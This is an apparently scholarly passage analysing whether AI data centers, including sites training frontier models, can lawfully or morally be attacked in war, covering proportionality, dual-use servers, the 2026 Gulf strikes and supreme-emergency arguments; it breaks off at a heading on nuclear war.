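The second part depends on the circumstances. If the ministry expects the model next month, destroying the site would deny the army a tool it is about to have. If delivery is three years away and the war will probably end this summer, the advantage is much more speculative, though the American manual says an advantage need not be immediate. The enemy should also ask whether the company keeps saved copies of the half-trained model. If it does, and can resume the run on rented chips, the strike might delay training by only a week.

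The commercial site is harder to attack lawfully. Its chips could do military work and the army might buy the finished model, but those possibilities alone do not make it a military objective. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol similarly treats a hotel, which could house troops, as civilian until an army uses it that way or intends to. If potential military use were enough, every large data center in a country at war would be a lawful target.

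### Intended future use

An enemy that wanted to attack the commercial site would therefore have to rely on its purpose. For Klonowska and Schmitt, a site qualifies only if the military will almost certainly use it. The American manual defines purpose more loosely, as intended or possible future use, and gives the example of civilian runways that an air force could switch to immediately if its own became unusable. Read literally, "possible" would cover nearly anything. The runway example is narrower, because an air force that has lost its runways obviously needs others and can land on them the same day. An unfinished model does not fit that example because it cannot replace anything the military has lost.

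Moffet and Travers would accept an explicit contract to host future military AI at a facility as evidence of purpose. This is consistent with the rule that a contract is not enough, because a contract that names the building shows what will happen there, not just that the company has a military customer. If the army in the example had booked the commercial site to run its targeting system from next month, the site would probably qualify. A minister's speech about winning the next war with AI would not be enough.

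This matters for unfinished data centers. In April Iran threatened to annihilate a planned AI complex in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, according to TechSpot. An unfinished commercial complex has no present use, so Iran would have to show what future users intended to do there, which it can't do just by naming the investors.

A stronger argument for preventive force than the mere possibility of military use is that no government at war would leave the most powerful AI in the world to schools and banks. States have requisitioned merchant ships and airliners in past wars. Even after the American government labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, it intended to keep using Claude in military systems for up to six months. Military use of a superintelligent model might therefore be as certain as any future use can be.

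That argument could be good for a run that is nearly complete, in a war already under way, especially if the government has taken charge of the project. It is much weaker for most training runs. Many produce a model that a competitor soon overtakes, and an army may use a successful one for routine office work such as writing letters. The army would also probably run the model somewhere other than where it was trained. Even if soldiers will one day use some company's model, that does not establish the purpose of a particular building where a company is training its next one. Similarly, a factory that makes ordinary vans does not become a military objective just because the army may buy a few next year.

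Early in a training run, destroying the data center might delay the model by months, but any military use of the model is still a guess. Once the army has adopted the model, the evidence of military use is good, but destroying the training site would achieve little because copies of the model exist elsewhere. An attacker will therefore be tempted to strike before there is good evidence, an error that the presumption of civilian status is meant to prevent.

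In peacetime the commercial site has even more protection, because there is no fighting for it to contribute to and the attacker would have to predict both a war and the model's part in it. On the first-shot view, a state that opens a war by bombing an enemy barracks has at least chosen a military objective. It might be able to say the same about the site working for the defence ministry, but not about the commercial site.

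### When the fear is an accident

Yudkowsky and others who expect AI to escape human control fear that outcome more than military use of AI. The military objective test fits their argument poorly, because the "military action" it refers to is action by a party to the conflict, and a model that escaped control would not be acting for either side.

Suppose a civilian laboratory stores a deadly virus carelessly, and the enemy fears an outbreak that would kill people in both countries. The laboratory is extremely dangerous, but it is not a military objective, because it contributes nothing to the war. Its carelessness may still justify demands for inspection and many other measures.

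Destroying an uncontrolled AI might bring a definite military advantage if the AI could disable the attacker's own army, but that would satisfy only the second half of the test. The target must also contribute to the enemy's military action. Putting out a forest fire could save an army's camp, but the forest contributes nothing to the enemy's operations.

The answer changes if the enemy's armed forces intend to release the system, or to give it control of weapons before anyone knows whether it is safe. The site would then contribute to military action in the same way as the site training a model for air operations. The possibility that the system could also escape would give the attacker another reason to act, but would not affect the building's legal status.

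Under the ordinary rule about targets, a reckless company with no military customers has more protection from attack than a careful one that works for an army, because the law of war governs fighting rather than safety. A government that wants to bomb a civilian data center to prevent an accident therefore has to argue for an exception to that rule.

### Whether supporting the economy is enough

The United States has long taken a wider view of military objectives than most countries. Its manuals include objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, as well as those that contribute to the fighting. The classic example is the Confederacy's cotton, which Union forces destroyed in the Civil War because its sale paid for weapons. In 2015 American aircraft bombed oil tankers and wells that financed the Islamic State. The ICRC and many lawyers reject the wider view because nearly every profitable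 business helps sustain a country at war.

Under the doctrine, data centers could become targets even if no soldier uses them. A state that earned much of its wartime income from selling AI services would depend on them somewhat as the Confederacy depended on cotton. An enemy could argue for attacking the computers that run the models for paying customers. The argument would be a bad one against an ordinary technology company, whose taxes pay for only a small part of a war. Oil and cotton, by contrast, were main sources of money for the Islamic State and the Confederacy. Buyers also could not use either commodity for food or banking while the seller was at war.

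The doctrine offers less support for an attack meant to stop a training run. Training costs a great deal and earns nothing until the company sells the model. The attacker would have to argue that the model will succeed, that its sales will become important to the state's finances, and that the money will then sustain a war. If the war has not begun, the American view does not apply, because an object cannot sustain fighting that has not started. Combining "possible" future use with war-sustaining value would avoid these difficulties, but it would make almost any promising industry a target.

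American officials also have a practical reason to read their own doctrine narrowly. According to Moffet and Travers, the world has over 12,000 data centers, and 45% of them are in the United States. If supporting a wartime economy is enough to make a data center a target, an enemy of the United States could use the doctrine to justify attacking more data centers than any enemy of China or Iran could.

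## Civilian users of a data center and the limits on attacking it

Suppose an army runs its targeting software in a commercial data center, and the building therefore qualifies as a military objective. A hospital may also keep its patient records there, and a bank may run its payments there. Armies often call such places "dual-use", but Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* that international law has no such category and treats every object as either a military objective or a civilian object. An attacker therefore has to consider the hospital's and the bank's losses only under the rules of proportionality and precaution, and lawyers disagree about how much of those losses the rules cover.

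### Whether the civilian servers count

In May 2021 Israel destroyed the Al-Jalaa Tower, a 12-storey building in Gaza that held flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas had occupied several floors and that those floors could not be brought down alone. It held that the military use of some floors made the whole tower a military objective, so damage to the flats and news offices did not count as incidental harm. Michael Schmitt reports in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021) that the armed forces of the United States and many other countries take much the same view. Denmark's military manual applies this view to objects that an attacker cannot effectively divide.

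Under this view, the attacker must still weigh the deaths it expects among civilians inside the building and nearby, and Israel also counts civilian property inside, such as furniture. Israeli and Danish forces sometimes spare the civilian parts of a building, but they regard this as policy, not law. Klonowska and Schmitt apply the view to data centers in their Just Security article on the Gulf strikes. The servers are probably fixed to the building and connected to one another, so they are part of the military objective, and a missile could destroy a hospital's servers without the attacker having to count that damage. Israel's practice of counting civilian property might help a hospital that rents floor space and brings its own machines, an arrangement that SMEX describes as a significant part of the Gulf market.

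The Red Cross agrees that the whole building is a military objective, but it thinks the attacker must also weigh the loss of the civilian part, or the loss of civilian use if the same object has both military and civilian uses. In a data center, this would include any servers that the attacker can identify as purely civilian. Without this rule, the Red Cross argues, a fairly minor military use could allow the attacker to ignore an important civilian one. For example, if a defence ministry rented one rack of servers out of a thousand, the attacker would not have to weigh the loss of the other 999.

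Schmitt objects that the treaty's wording does not allow this. The proportionality rule covers damage only to civilian objects, so a building that is wholly a military objective has no civilian part to weigh. He also fears that the Red Cross's view would encourage armies to move into large civilian buildings.

The textual objection is a good one, but it depends on treating the building as a single object, as both views do. Schmitt suggests instead that if an attacker can identify and strike only the part the enemy uses, that part is the military objective and the rest stays civilian; otherwise the whole building is the objective. An attacker able to hit only the hall of a data center that the enemy uses would have to spare the next hall, while a less precise attacker could lawfully destroy both. Advanced armed forces dislike a rule that restricts them more than it restricts their enemies,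 and Schmitt knew of no state that had adopted it. But the duty of precaution already requires more of an army with better weapons.

Shue and Wippman (2002), in *Limiting Attacks on Dual-Use Facilities Performing Indispensable Civilian Functions*, use an example to show what is wrong with ignoring the civilian part of a dual-use facility. If a country has two adjacent power plants, one for the army and one for civilians, an enemy that bombs the army's plant must count the damage to the civilian one. If a single plant supplies both, the permissive reading does not count the damage to the civilian supply, although just as many people lose their electricity. Under that reading, the legal protection of a data center's civilian customers could similarly depend on whether they share a building with the military.

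Cloud computing often has no physical separation between military and civilian use. Servers reserved for one customer resemble flats in a tower, but servers that switch between customers are more like a bridge that carries both tanks and food. Schmitt discusses such a bridge, at Mostar in Bosnia, whose destruction in 1993 cut off a Muslim enclave from food and medicine. The whole bridge had a military use, so there was no separate civilian part whose loss could be weighed, but he thinks the court was right to consider what happened to the people who depended on it. For much of the cloud, this indirect harm will matter more than which servers are destroyed.

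### Which indirect harm counts

Lawyers call such harm a reverberating effect. The best-known case is the bombing of Iraq's electricity system in 1991, which crippled water purification and sewage treatment and left hospitals with erratic power. Shue and Wippman cite an estimate that more than 70,000 civilians died as a result. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, pointed out that UN sanctions and Saddam Hussein's reluctance to repair the plants prolonged the damage. An attacker has to count only the harm it should have expected, but much of this harm was foreseeable.

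Schmitt says most lawyers now accept that an attacker must count indirect harm if it is foreseeable and not too remote. The American manual counts patients who die "very soon after the attack" because their hospital has lost power, but excludes remote harms as too hard to predict. It adds that protecting a population is primarily the responsibility of whoever controls it. Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* relied on this passage in March 2026 to argue that the United States could lawfully attack Iran's power plants.

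The indirect effects of attacking a data center are hard to predict, because outsiders can rarely find out which services the building hosts. But an attacker that does not know whether a hospital depends on the building has no basis for saying that the expected harm is small. Shue and Wippman ask states to make at least a good-faith effort to estimate indirect effects, and an attack on a large commercial data center should be expected to have some.

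The kind of harm matters as well as the delay. Deaths and physical injuries count in a proportionality assessment. Experts at an ICRC meeting on proportionality agreed that stress and inconvenience do not, but they disagreed about serious mental illness and even about physical illness. One expert thought it absurd to count the damage to a sewage pipe but not the sickness of children whose kindergarten the pipe flooded. Klonowska and Schmitt say it is unsettled whether a system's loss of function ever counts in itself. In their view, people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts would count only if this eventually harmed them physically, for example through severe hunger.

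### Whether data is an object

A server is an object, but it is less clear whether the data on it is. Erasing a hospital's records while its machines still work damages civilian property only if data is an object. If it is not, then even when an attack destroys the disks holding those records, only the value of the disks counts as civilian damage. UNIDIR (2026) found that states disagree about whether data is an object and about which cyber operations amount to an "attack". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts thought data was not an object because it is intangible.

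The Red Cross has warned that destroying essential civilian data can bring government services and businesses to a standstill. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* quotes the warning and argues for interpreting the law in a way that keeps up with technology. That seems right for a hospital's records. Burning them on paper would damage civilian objects, and patients should not lose protection because the hospital digitized them.

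Treating data as an object would also have a drawback for civilians. UNIDIR's article on the Gulf strikes notes that military files in a shared data center might then be military objectives, which an enemy could attack by destroying part of the building. Data is easier to copy than paper, so the harm to a civilian customer depends on whether it has another copy. A bank with a second copy abroad loses some time and money if the first is destroyed, while a clinic with only one copy may lose everything. The attacker will seldom know which customers have other copies.

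### What failed in the Gulf

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 give some idea of what civilian users lose. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 AWS products were down in the region at first, mostly services that other companies build on, such as storage and databases. The companies affected included Careem and Talabat, which deliver food, the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay, and the trading app Sarwa. EnterpriseAM, a business news site also knocked offline, reported that all five were working again while the app and contact center of the bank ADCB were still down. Buzatu adds transport, logistics and government systems to the list.

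Reports of the outage name companies but do not give the number of people who lost a service or how long they went without it. SMEX warns that such an attack could cause hospitals to lose patient records and make fatal medication errors, but the services it lists as disrupted were commercial.

Customers who could move their work elsewhere recovered much faster than the data centers did. EnterpriseAM got its website back online by switching to AWS servers elsewhere and restoring the missing data by hand from its office systems. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted at the end of April and expected repairs to take several more months. In mid-September, AWS gave up on recovering anything that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of buildings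 meant to back each other up. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that, according to AWS, most customers had by then resumed work in other regions. AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

Most of this harm would hardly count in a legal assessment of proportionality. Failed deliveries and locked bank accounts are inconveniences unless someone is physically hurt. Permanent loss of data is more serious, but it counts only if data is legally an object.

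The outages also show why an attacker should assess the combined civilian harm of its strikes. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' backup plans could cope with losing one of the UAE's three zones, but not two at once. Shue and Wippman had noticed the same problem with power stations, where planners assess each target separately even though the serious harm comes from losing several. An attacker who justifies the second strike by the advantage of the whole campaign should also have to count the civilian harm the campaign causes.

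Data centers may be more vital than the experience of the Gulf suggests. Customers there had working internet connections and could rent computers on other continents. The same strikes might do much more harm to a country that had lost its cables, or whose hospitals kept no copies of their data abroad.

### A stricter rule for services people need to survive

Shue and Wippman argue that even counting all foreseeable indirect harm in the proportionality test is not enough. The test compares unlike things, such as the value of disabling an enemy's radar and the lives of people who will drink dirty water. When the answer is uncertain, commanders tend to favour the attack. One study they quote found that in the Gulf War the military advantage always outweighed civilian casualties, as long as attackers did not target civilians directly and planners took care.

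Additional Protocol I gives extra protection to objects "indispensable to the survival of the civilian population", such as drinking water installations. But an attacker can usually avoid the main prohibition by saying it bombed a power plant to disable radar, not to deprive people of water. Shue and Wippman would therefore allow an attack on a facility with an indispensable civilian function only for a "compelling" military advantage. An attacker without one could still strike the radar itself or briefly interrupt the power.

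This protection might cover a data center that runs emergency dispatch, hospital records or the controls of a water system, but it would not cover one that mostly streams films. A hospital can move its records to another continent in advance, but it cannot do this with the electricity it gets from a power plant. Whether a data center is indispensable should therefore depend on how soon its vital services could resume elsewhere.

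Schmitt's worry about incentives also applies here, because an army would have a reason to rent space beside the hospital's records. But the hospital's presence would mainly shield work of little military importance, since the enemy would have a compelling reason to attack if the army put something decisive there.

### A data center with four kinds of customer

In a hypothetical example, two states are at war, and a company in one of them runs a large data center. The company uses 60% of the capacity to train a frontier model for general sale. Banks use 20% for payments, hospitals use 15% for patient records, and the defence ministry uses 5% to plan current air operations. The ministry's work makes the site a military objective. Twelve people work there at night, and the enemy expects that a missile strike then would kill six of them.

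Forty patients normally die in the hospitals each day. Without their records, doctors would make more mistakes, and the enemy expects deaths to rise by 5%, or two a day. The hospitals would need five days to restore the records from backups, so the enemy expects ten additional deaths in total. A million bank customers would be unable to pay by card for three days, but the enemy expects nobody to die or fall ill because of that.

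The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. This example assumes that disrupting the ministry's planning would justify at most ten.

Under the American approach, the enemy counts the staff and the patients who die very soon after the strike. If "very soon" means within a day, the total is eight and the strike is lawful. Under the Red Cross's approach, the enemy counts foreseeable deaths on all five days, a total of sixteen, plus the destruction of the 95% of servers that serve civilians, and the strike is unlawful.

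| Case | American approach | Red Cross approach |
|---|---|---|
| Night strike, records restored after five days | 6 + 2 = 8 deaths: lawful | 6 + 10 = 16 deaths: unlawful |
| Night strike, records restored after one day | 6 + 2 = 8 deaths: lawful | 6 + 2 = 8 deaths: lawful, unless the loss of civilian servers tips the balance |
| Night strike after all staff have left, records restored after five days | 0 + 2 = 2 deaths: lawful | 0 + 10 = 10 deaths: at the limit, so the civilian servers decide |
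| Daytime strike with 60 staff, half of whom die | 30 + 2 = 32 deaths: unlawful | 30 + 10 = 40 deaths: unlawful |

For the night strike, the Red Cross's total exceeds ten if the hospitals need more than two days to recover. The result also depends on the size of the military advantage. If the ministry could resume its planning elsewhere within an hour, the advantage might justify only five deaths, and the strike would be unlawful under both approaches. If the advantage would justify 20 deaths, the number of deaths would not make the strike unlawful under either approach. Based on deaths alone, the two approaches disagree when the advantage would justify at least eight but fewer than sixteen. The banks' million customers do not affect any of these results.

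Under Schmitt's alternative, an enemy with a missile precise enough to hit only the ministry's servers would have to do so. Shue and Wippman would probably forbid destroying the whole site in any of the four cases, since the hospitals' records are vital and disrupting 5% of a data center is unlikely to give the enemy a compelling advantage.

The enemy may care much more about the training run than about the ministry, and might be tempted to use the ministry's 5% as a legal reason for destroying the training run's 60%. But the model is for general sale, so delaying it offers no definite military advantage to weigh against the deaths. Mark Lattimer notes that, according to the International Criminal Court, an operation can be a criminal attack on civilians even if it also targets a legitimate military objective (*Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, Articles of War, 2026). By similar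 reasoning, an enemy that strikes to stop the training run may be attacking a civilian object. The whole-building view would let the enemy answer that the training servers are part of the same military objective as the rest of the building, which is another reason to doubt that view.

The enemy might instead argue that stopping a dangerous model protects civilians. Several experts at the Red Cross meeting thought that protecting civilians could count as a military advantage. Otherwise, they argued, an army might not be allowed to stop a lone fighter on his way to commit a massacre if that would also kill a bystander. Others doubted that such an advantage was "military". Even the first group had attacks on civilians in mind, and training a commercial model is not an attack. Whether a great enough danger could justify breaking the rule is a separate question.

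One could also object that harm is not "incidental" when 95% of what the attack destroys is civilian. Sari's name for this view is the Lesser Effect Thesis: civilian harm is incidental only if it is a side effect of the attack and not the main one. The thesis would give the hospitals a simple argument against the attack. But it might also forbid an attack on a missile launcher with a crew of two if three civilians were likely to die, however many people the launcher's missile could kill. Weighing the civilian harm against the military advantage is harder, but it avoids that result.

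### Less harmful ways to stop the military work

Before comparing totals, the enemy must look for a less harmful way to stop the ministry's planning. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest a cyber operation that cuts off the military's access or disables particular servers, which in the example might kill nobody. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also prefer cyberattacks to bombing, which they think is probably unnecessary.

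But the ministry, the banks and the hospitals may all rely on the same software. Malicious code meant for one customer could spread to the others, or to the company's data centers in neutral countries, and destroy records that a short power failure would leave intact. The law may also restrict such an operation less than a missile strike. If data is not an object and an "attack" requires physical damage, the proportionality rule may not apply to an operation that only erases files. Schmitt thinks a duty of constant care towards civilians would still apply, but that duty is much vaguer than the proportionality rule.

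Cutting a data center's electricity supply avoids an explosion near its staff. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO sometimes used weapons designed to interrupt power only temporarily, partly to limit lasting harm to civilians. The Modern War Institute notes, however, that data centers typically have industrial-scale backup generators. The data center might therefore keep running while nearby homes and clinics lost power. If a site has its own power station, a failure there need not affect anyone else's supply.

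A warning can save the staff. Israel gave the occupants of the Al-Jalaa Tower an hour to leave, and they did. In the example, a warning prevents six expected deaths but does not help the patients, unless the hospitals can also use the hour to copy their records. The ministry could use the same hour to move its planning, which might make the strike pointless. The case for a warning is therefore good when the aim is to destroy machines that the ministry cannot easily replace, and weaker when the aim is to destroy files. A night strike also spares some staff because fewer people are at work, but firefighters will still come. After the Gulf strikes, firefighting caused further water damage to the equipment, according to Fortune (2026).

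An attacker could also strike before the data center opens, when builders are on site but no one is using it yet. Israel gave a similar reason for the timing of its 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor, saying that bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. An early strike would spare the hospitals in the example, though they would have to change their plans. But the rule of precaution governs how to attack a military objective, and an unfinished data center does not become one because striking it early would harm fewer civilians.

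### What the defender owes its own civilians

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I also requires the state that controls a data center to do what is feasible to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military objectives away from them. Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to do this with computing. A state can keep its military work out of shared data centers entirely, as South Korea tried to do with a dedicated defence data center. They say that when North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. A state that relies on a commercial provider can ask for physically separate buildings or self-contained modules like those Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If neither is feasible, the state can at least avoid sharing a site with hospitals and banks.

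Separating customers by software is cheaper than separating them physically, but it gives no protection against a missile strike. Buzatu recommends it only where full separation is not possible. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires physical separation and who should provide it. Armies use commercial clouds because they offer more computing power than governments can easily build, so a rule that forbade all sharing would probably fail. A rule that only kept targeting software away from patient records would be much easier for armies to follow. In the example, the ministry needs only 5% of the capacity, and moving its work elsewhere would remove the enemy's legal reason for attacking the site.

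An army may prefer to stay in a data center full of patients' records because their presence gives the enemy a reason to hesitate. A separate military data center is an easier target, both legally and practically. Article 58 is meant to prevent states from using their own civilians this way, although Shue and Wippman observe that states often violate it.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that states use inspections to distinguish "destabilizing" AI projects from data centers that only run consumer services. It also proposes building large AI data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. Cheap energy is already drawing builders away from cities, and the Modern War Institute reports that 67% of new American facilities are planned for rural areas.

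Remote siting protects the people who live near a data center but not the people who use it. A patient in the capital may depend on a server in a desert 500 miles away. The proposal works best for a site that only trains models, since it has no outside users to harm, though it still has staff. In the example, moving the whole data center to the desert would change none of the numbers in the table, and moving only the training run would leave the hospitals sharing a data center with the ministry.

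The strategy may also conflict with the defender's duties. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest AI data centers, because deterrence depends on each side being able to destroy the other's. But bunkers are an ordinary way to protect civilian services in wartime. In September, Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the UAE was considering underground sites. If one building holds both hospital records and a frontier training run, a rival cannot easily tell which one the fortification is meant to protect. Housing them separately would help here too, since a state could then protect the hospital's servers and leave the training run exposed.

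If the defender fails to separate military from civilian uses, some lawyers would put much of the blame for civilian harm on the defender. Lasley (2025) argues that a state that develops malicious cyberweapons on a nuclear facility's computer systems forfeits the facility's special protection and owes its own people safeguards against the attacks that may follow. The American manual's remark about primary responsibility supports a similar view. This view has some merit, because a government that hides its targeting software among hospital records has wronged the patients and has less standing to complain when the enemy hits the building.

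But the patients have not forfeited anything. They did not choose the ministry as a neighbour and probably never heard of it. In the Gulf, the tenant might even have been a foreign army that the host government's own hospitals could not have discovered. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. One party's blame also does not reduce the other's. If a landlord locks the fire exit and a stranger burns the house down, both are responsible for the deaths, and the arsonist is no less to blame because of the lock. The enemy in the example must therefore still count all the patients the law requires it to count, even if the ministry endangered them on purpose.

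## Whether the scale of the danger can override civilian immunity

Suppose a company is training a general-purpose model in a data center, and a foreign government is convinced that the model could kill or enslave everyone. No army uses the data center, so it is not a military objective. Destroying it would kill 200 civilians, some of them staff and the rest patients at hospitals that rely on its servers. The ordinary rules forbid the strike, but the government might reply that saving humanity justifies breaking them.

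The argument from the scale of the danger does not depend on anything the victims have done, so it applies to a cleaner as much as to an engineer. The government need not claim that a researcher is liable to attack. It can admit that she and everyone else in the building keep their rights, and that killing them would wrong them.

### Walzer's two conditions

Walzer allows a state to attack civilians deliberately only in a supreme emergency, when the danger is both close and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Leaders facing defeat often say they have no other choice, so he asks what defeat would bring. He counts the enslavement or massacre of a people as horrifying enough, but not the loss of some territory or the payment of heavy indemnities.

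Walzer's example is Britain between 1940 and 1942. Germany had beaten France, and Bomber Command was Britain's only means of attacking Germany itself. Its crews could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. He thinks that if bombing cities was the only way to stop a Nazi victory, British leaders had to "wager this determinate crime" against an immeasurable evil. If another way had a reasonable chance of working, they had to take it. He rejects the comforting thought that the dead were Germans and some of them Nazis, and says that a leader who gives such an order must accept "the burdens of criminality".

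The law of armed conflict has no exception that lifts civilian immunity when the danger is great enough. The closest is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether a state may use them when its survival is at stake.

### Harming people as the lesser evil

McMahan and Frowe derive a similar exception from ordinary morality. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people think he may turn it. The person on the side track is not liable to be harmed, so the justification has to rest entirely on saving the five. Both philosophers require the harm averted to be much greater than the harm done, and greater still if the victim's death is a means rather than a side effect. Frowe has also argued that someone with such a justification is usually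 required to act, unless acting would demand too great a sacrifice from him. If she is right, a government that could justify the strike would normally have a duty to carry it out, which would make an error in its reasoning more dangerous.

Threshold deontologists hold that moral rules bind people until the harm from following them reaches some very high threshold. That threshold is hard to set. If it is 1,000 lives, a person may kill an innocent person to save 1,000 people but not to save 999.

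A lesser-evil justification suits advocates of striking AI projects better than Walzer's does, because it does not separately require the danger to be imminent. If a catastrophe were certain to come in ten years and only a strike today could stop it, the ten-year wait would not count against the strike. But the attacker would need numerical estimates to show that the strike would prevent enough harm to justify it.

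### Eight thousand lives in expectation

If the strike kills 200 people and lowers the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, a net gain of 7,800. The break-even point is a reduction of one in 40 million.

| Fall in the chance of eight billion deaths | Lives saved in expectation | Balance after 200 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80,000,000 | +79,999,800 |
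| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | +799,800 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | +7,800 |
| 1 in 40 million | 200 | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | −192 |

Nobody can tell which row is right, because there are no past human extinctions to check the estimates against. The effect of a strike is even harder to estimate than the danger, because it depends on what the company, its government and its competitors do next. Beard, who has studied how people put numbers on existential risks, notes that policymakers can rank risks without accurate probabilities but need them to weigh costs against benefits. Justifying a strike requires weighing costs against benefits. A strike could also raise the danger, perhaps by driving the project into secrecy. If it is as likely to raise the danger by one in a million as to lower it by the same amount, it saves nobody in expectation and still kills 200 people.

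Even if the strike must provide a much larger benefit, a tiny reduction in risk is usually enough to meet the requirement, because eight billion lives are at stake. If the strike must save 100 times as many people as the 200 it kills, it has to save 20,000 in expectation, which takes a reduction in risk of only one in 400,000.

The calculation also applies to targets other than data centers, so a government could use it to justify bombing a university that teaches machine learning, or killing a million people to lower the chance of extinction by slightly more than one in 8,000.

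The forum discussion *Is existential risk a useless category?* quotes a similar case that the mathematician Olle Häggström imagined in 2016. The CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who decided only by the expected number of lives saved might order a nuclear assault to kill everyone in Germany. If he counted only people alive today, he would be killing more than 80 million people to save an expected 8,000, but the expected number saved would exceed the number killed once he included future generations. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. A one-in-a-million reduction is a hundred times larger, so it would be worth at least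 ten billion. Bostrom was arguing for work to prevent catastrophes and did not propose attacking anyone, but a government could use the same figure to justify an attack.

Häggström answered that destroying Germany would raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million. He also concluded that nobody may do certain things, however much future value is at stake. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield replies that this is an old objection to every kind of consequentialism, and that the real probabilities are much larger. He cites an estimate of one in six for an existential catastrophe this century and thinks good policies could reduce the risk by 1–10%. This fairly answers the charge that concern about extinction relies on tiny probabilities, but Belfield had policies like arms control in mind. Destroying one building might hardly reduce the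 risk, even if the total risk is one in six.

Ignoring all very small probabilities would not solve the problem. *Thinking long-term, vast and slow* considers ignoring any risk of destroying the world below one in ten billion, which is less than one death in expectation. The risk used to justify the strike is far above that limit. A limit high enough to rule out the strike would also require governments to ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a physics experiment would end the world, when they should obviously stop such an experiment. A better answer is that a tiny, unverified probability can be a good reason to cancel an experiment but a bad reason to kill 200 people, because cancelling an experiment doesn't violate anyone's right to life.

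### Whether the danger is extreme and close

Human extinction would be worse than anything Britain faced in 1940, so it easily meets the condition that the danger be extreme. Subjugation by a foreign power might meet it too, but much of what strategists fear is milder. Delaney, for example, estimates how likely China is to expect "near-total disempowerment", which he defines to include losing its status as a great power. Losing that status would not justify killing civilians, since most countries already live without it.

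It is less clear that the danger is close, since even Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years. An attacker can answer that the last chance to act may come early. Walzer gives up strict imminence when he discusses which side may strike first, and asks instead for a "sufficient threat", meaning that the other state clearly intends to injure, is actively preparing to do so, and will become much more dangerous if its victim waits. A training run might meet the last condition, but a company that hopes to sell its model doesn't intend to injure anyone. In any case, Walzer applies this looser standard to when a state may start fighting, and keeps strict imminence for deliberate attacks on civilians.

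A distant threat is easier to misjudge. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 it emerged that German scientists had made little progress. Walzer says this ended the American scientists' supreme emergency, but the project continued and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. Albert Einstein later said that he would never have "lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail. A government watching a rival's AI project could make the same mistake, and if it struck early, it would kill people before anyone could discover the error.

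If a laboratory refused to stop when it was days away from releasing a system it could not control, the danger would be imminent enough to meet Walzer's standard. But the proposals for preventive force mostly concern much earlier stages.

### Delay and removal

The British leaders hoped that bombing would help to defeat Germany, and defeating Germany would end the danger. Attacking a data center would rarely end the danger, because the company may have saved copies of the model, other companies are doing similar work, and the methods are widely known. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A campaign that met Delaney's threshold of a six-month delay might therefore only let the second-placed country catch up.

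A six-month delay could be enough for a government that fears domination, because it closes the gap. For a government that fears an accident, the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If researchers use the six months to make the system safer, the chance might fall to 9.9%, which saves eight million lives in expectation. If the company rebuilds in a bunker and skips its safety tests, the chance might rise to 10.1%, which adds eight million expected deaths. Both outcomes are plausible. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret nuclear programme.

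Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage would hold off the most destabilising projects for "some years", until states can agree on limits that they can verify. They do not claim that it would remove the danger. The best argument for delay is that a few years might be enough to negotiate a treaty. But the justification for the 200 deaths then depends on diplomacy that may fail, and that the strike itself could make harder. If the talks drag on, the attacker may have to strike again each time the rival rebuilds, and ten such strikes would kill 2,000 people.

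### An attacker with its own project

A state able to bomb a rival's data center may well be training frontier models too. Suppose each side's project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, which makes the combined risk 9.75%. Destroying the rival's project would reduce the risk to 5%, but the attacker could achieve the same reduction without killing anyone by closing its own project. A government that says it is bombing civilians to save humanity from an accident should therefore have stopped its own project first.

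Walzer makes a similar point about Hiroshima. Defenders of the atomic bombings argued that the bombings prevented a much bloodier invasion and more firebombing. Walzer replies that the Americans were themselves threatening that slaughter, because they insisted on unconditional surrender. He argues that they owed Japan an attempt at negotiation before using the bomb.

A government that fears domination has a better answer, because stopping its own project would put it behind and make the outcome it fears more likely. But it can offer to stop if the rival does. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI if the United States slowed down. The attacker cannot claim that it had no other choice unless it has made a fair offer that both sides could verify. If the rival refuses such an offer, the attacker's case becomes much stronger.

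### The risk of nuclear war

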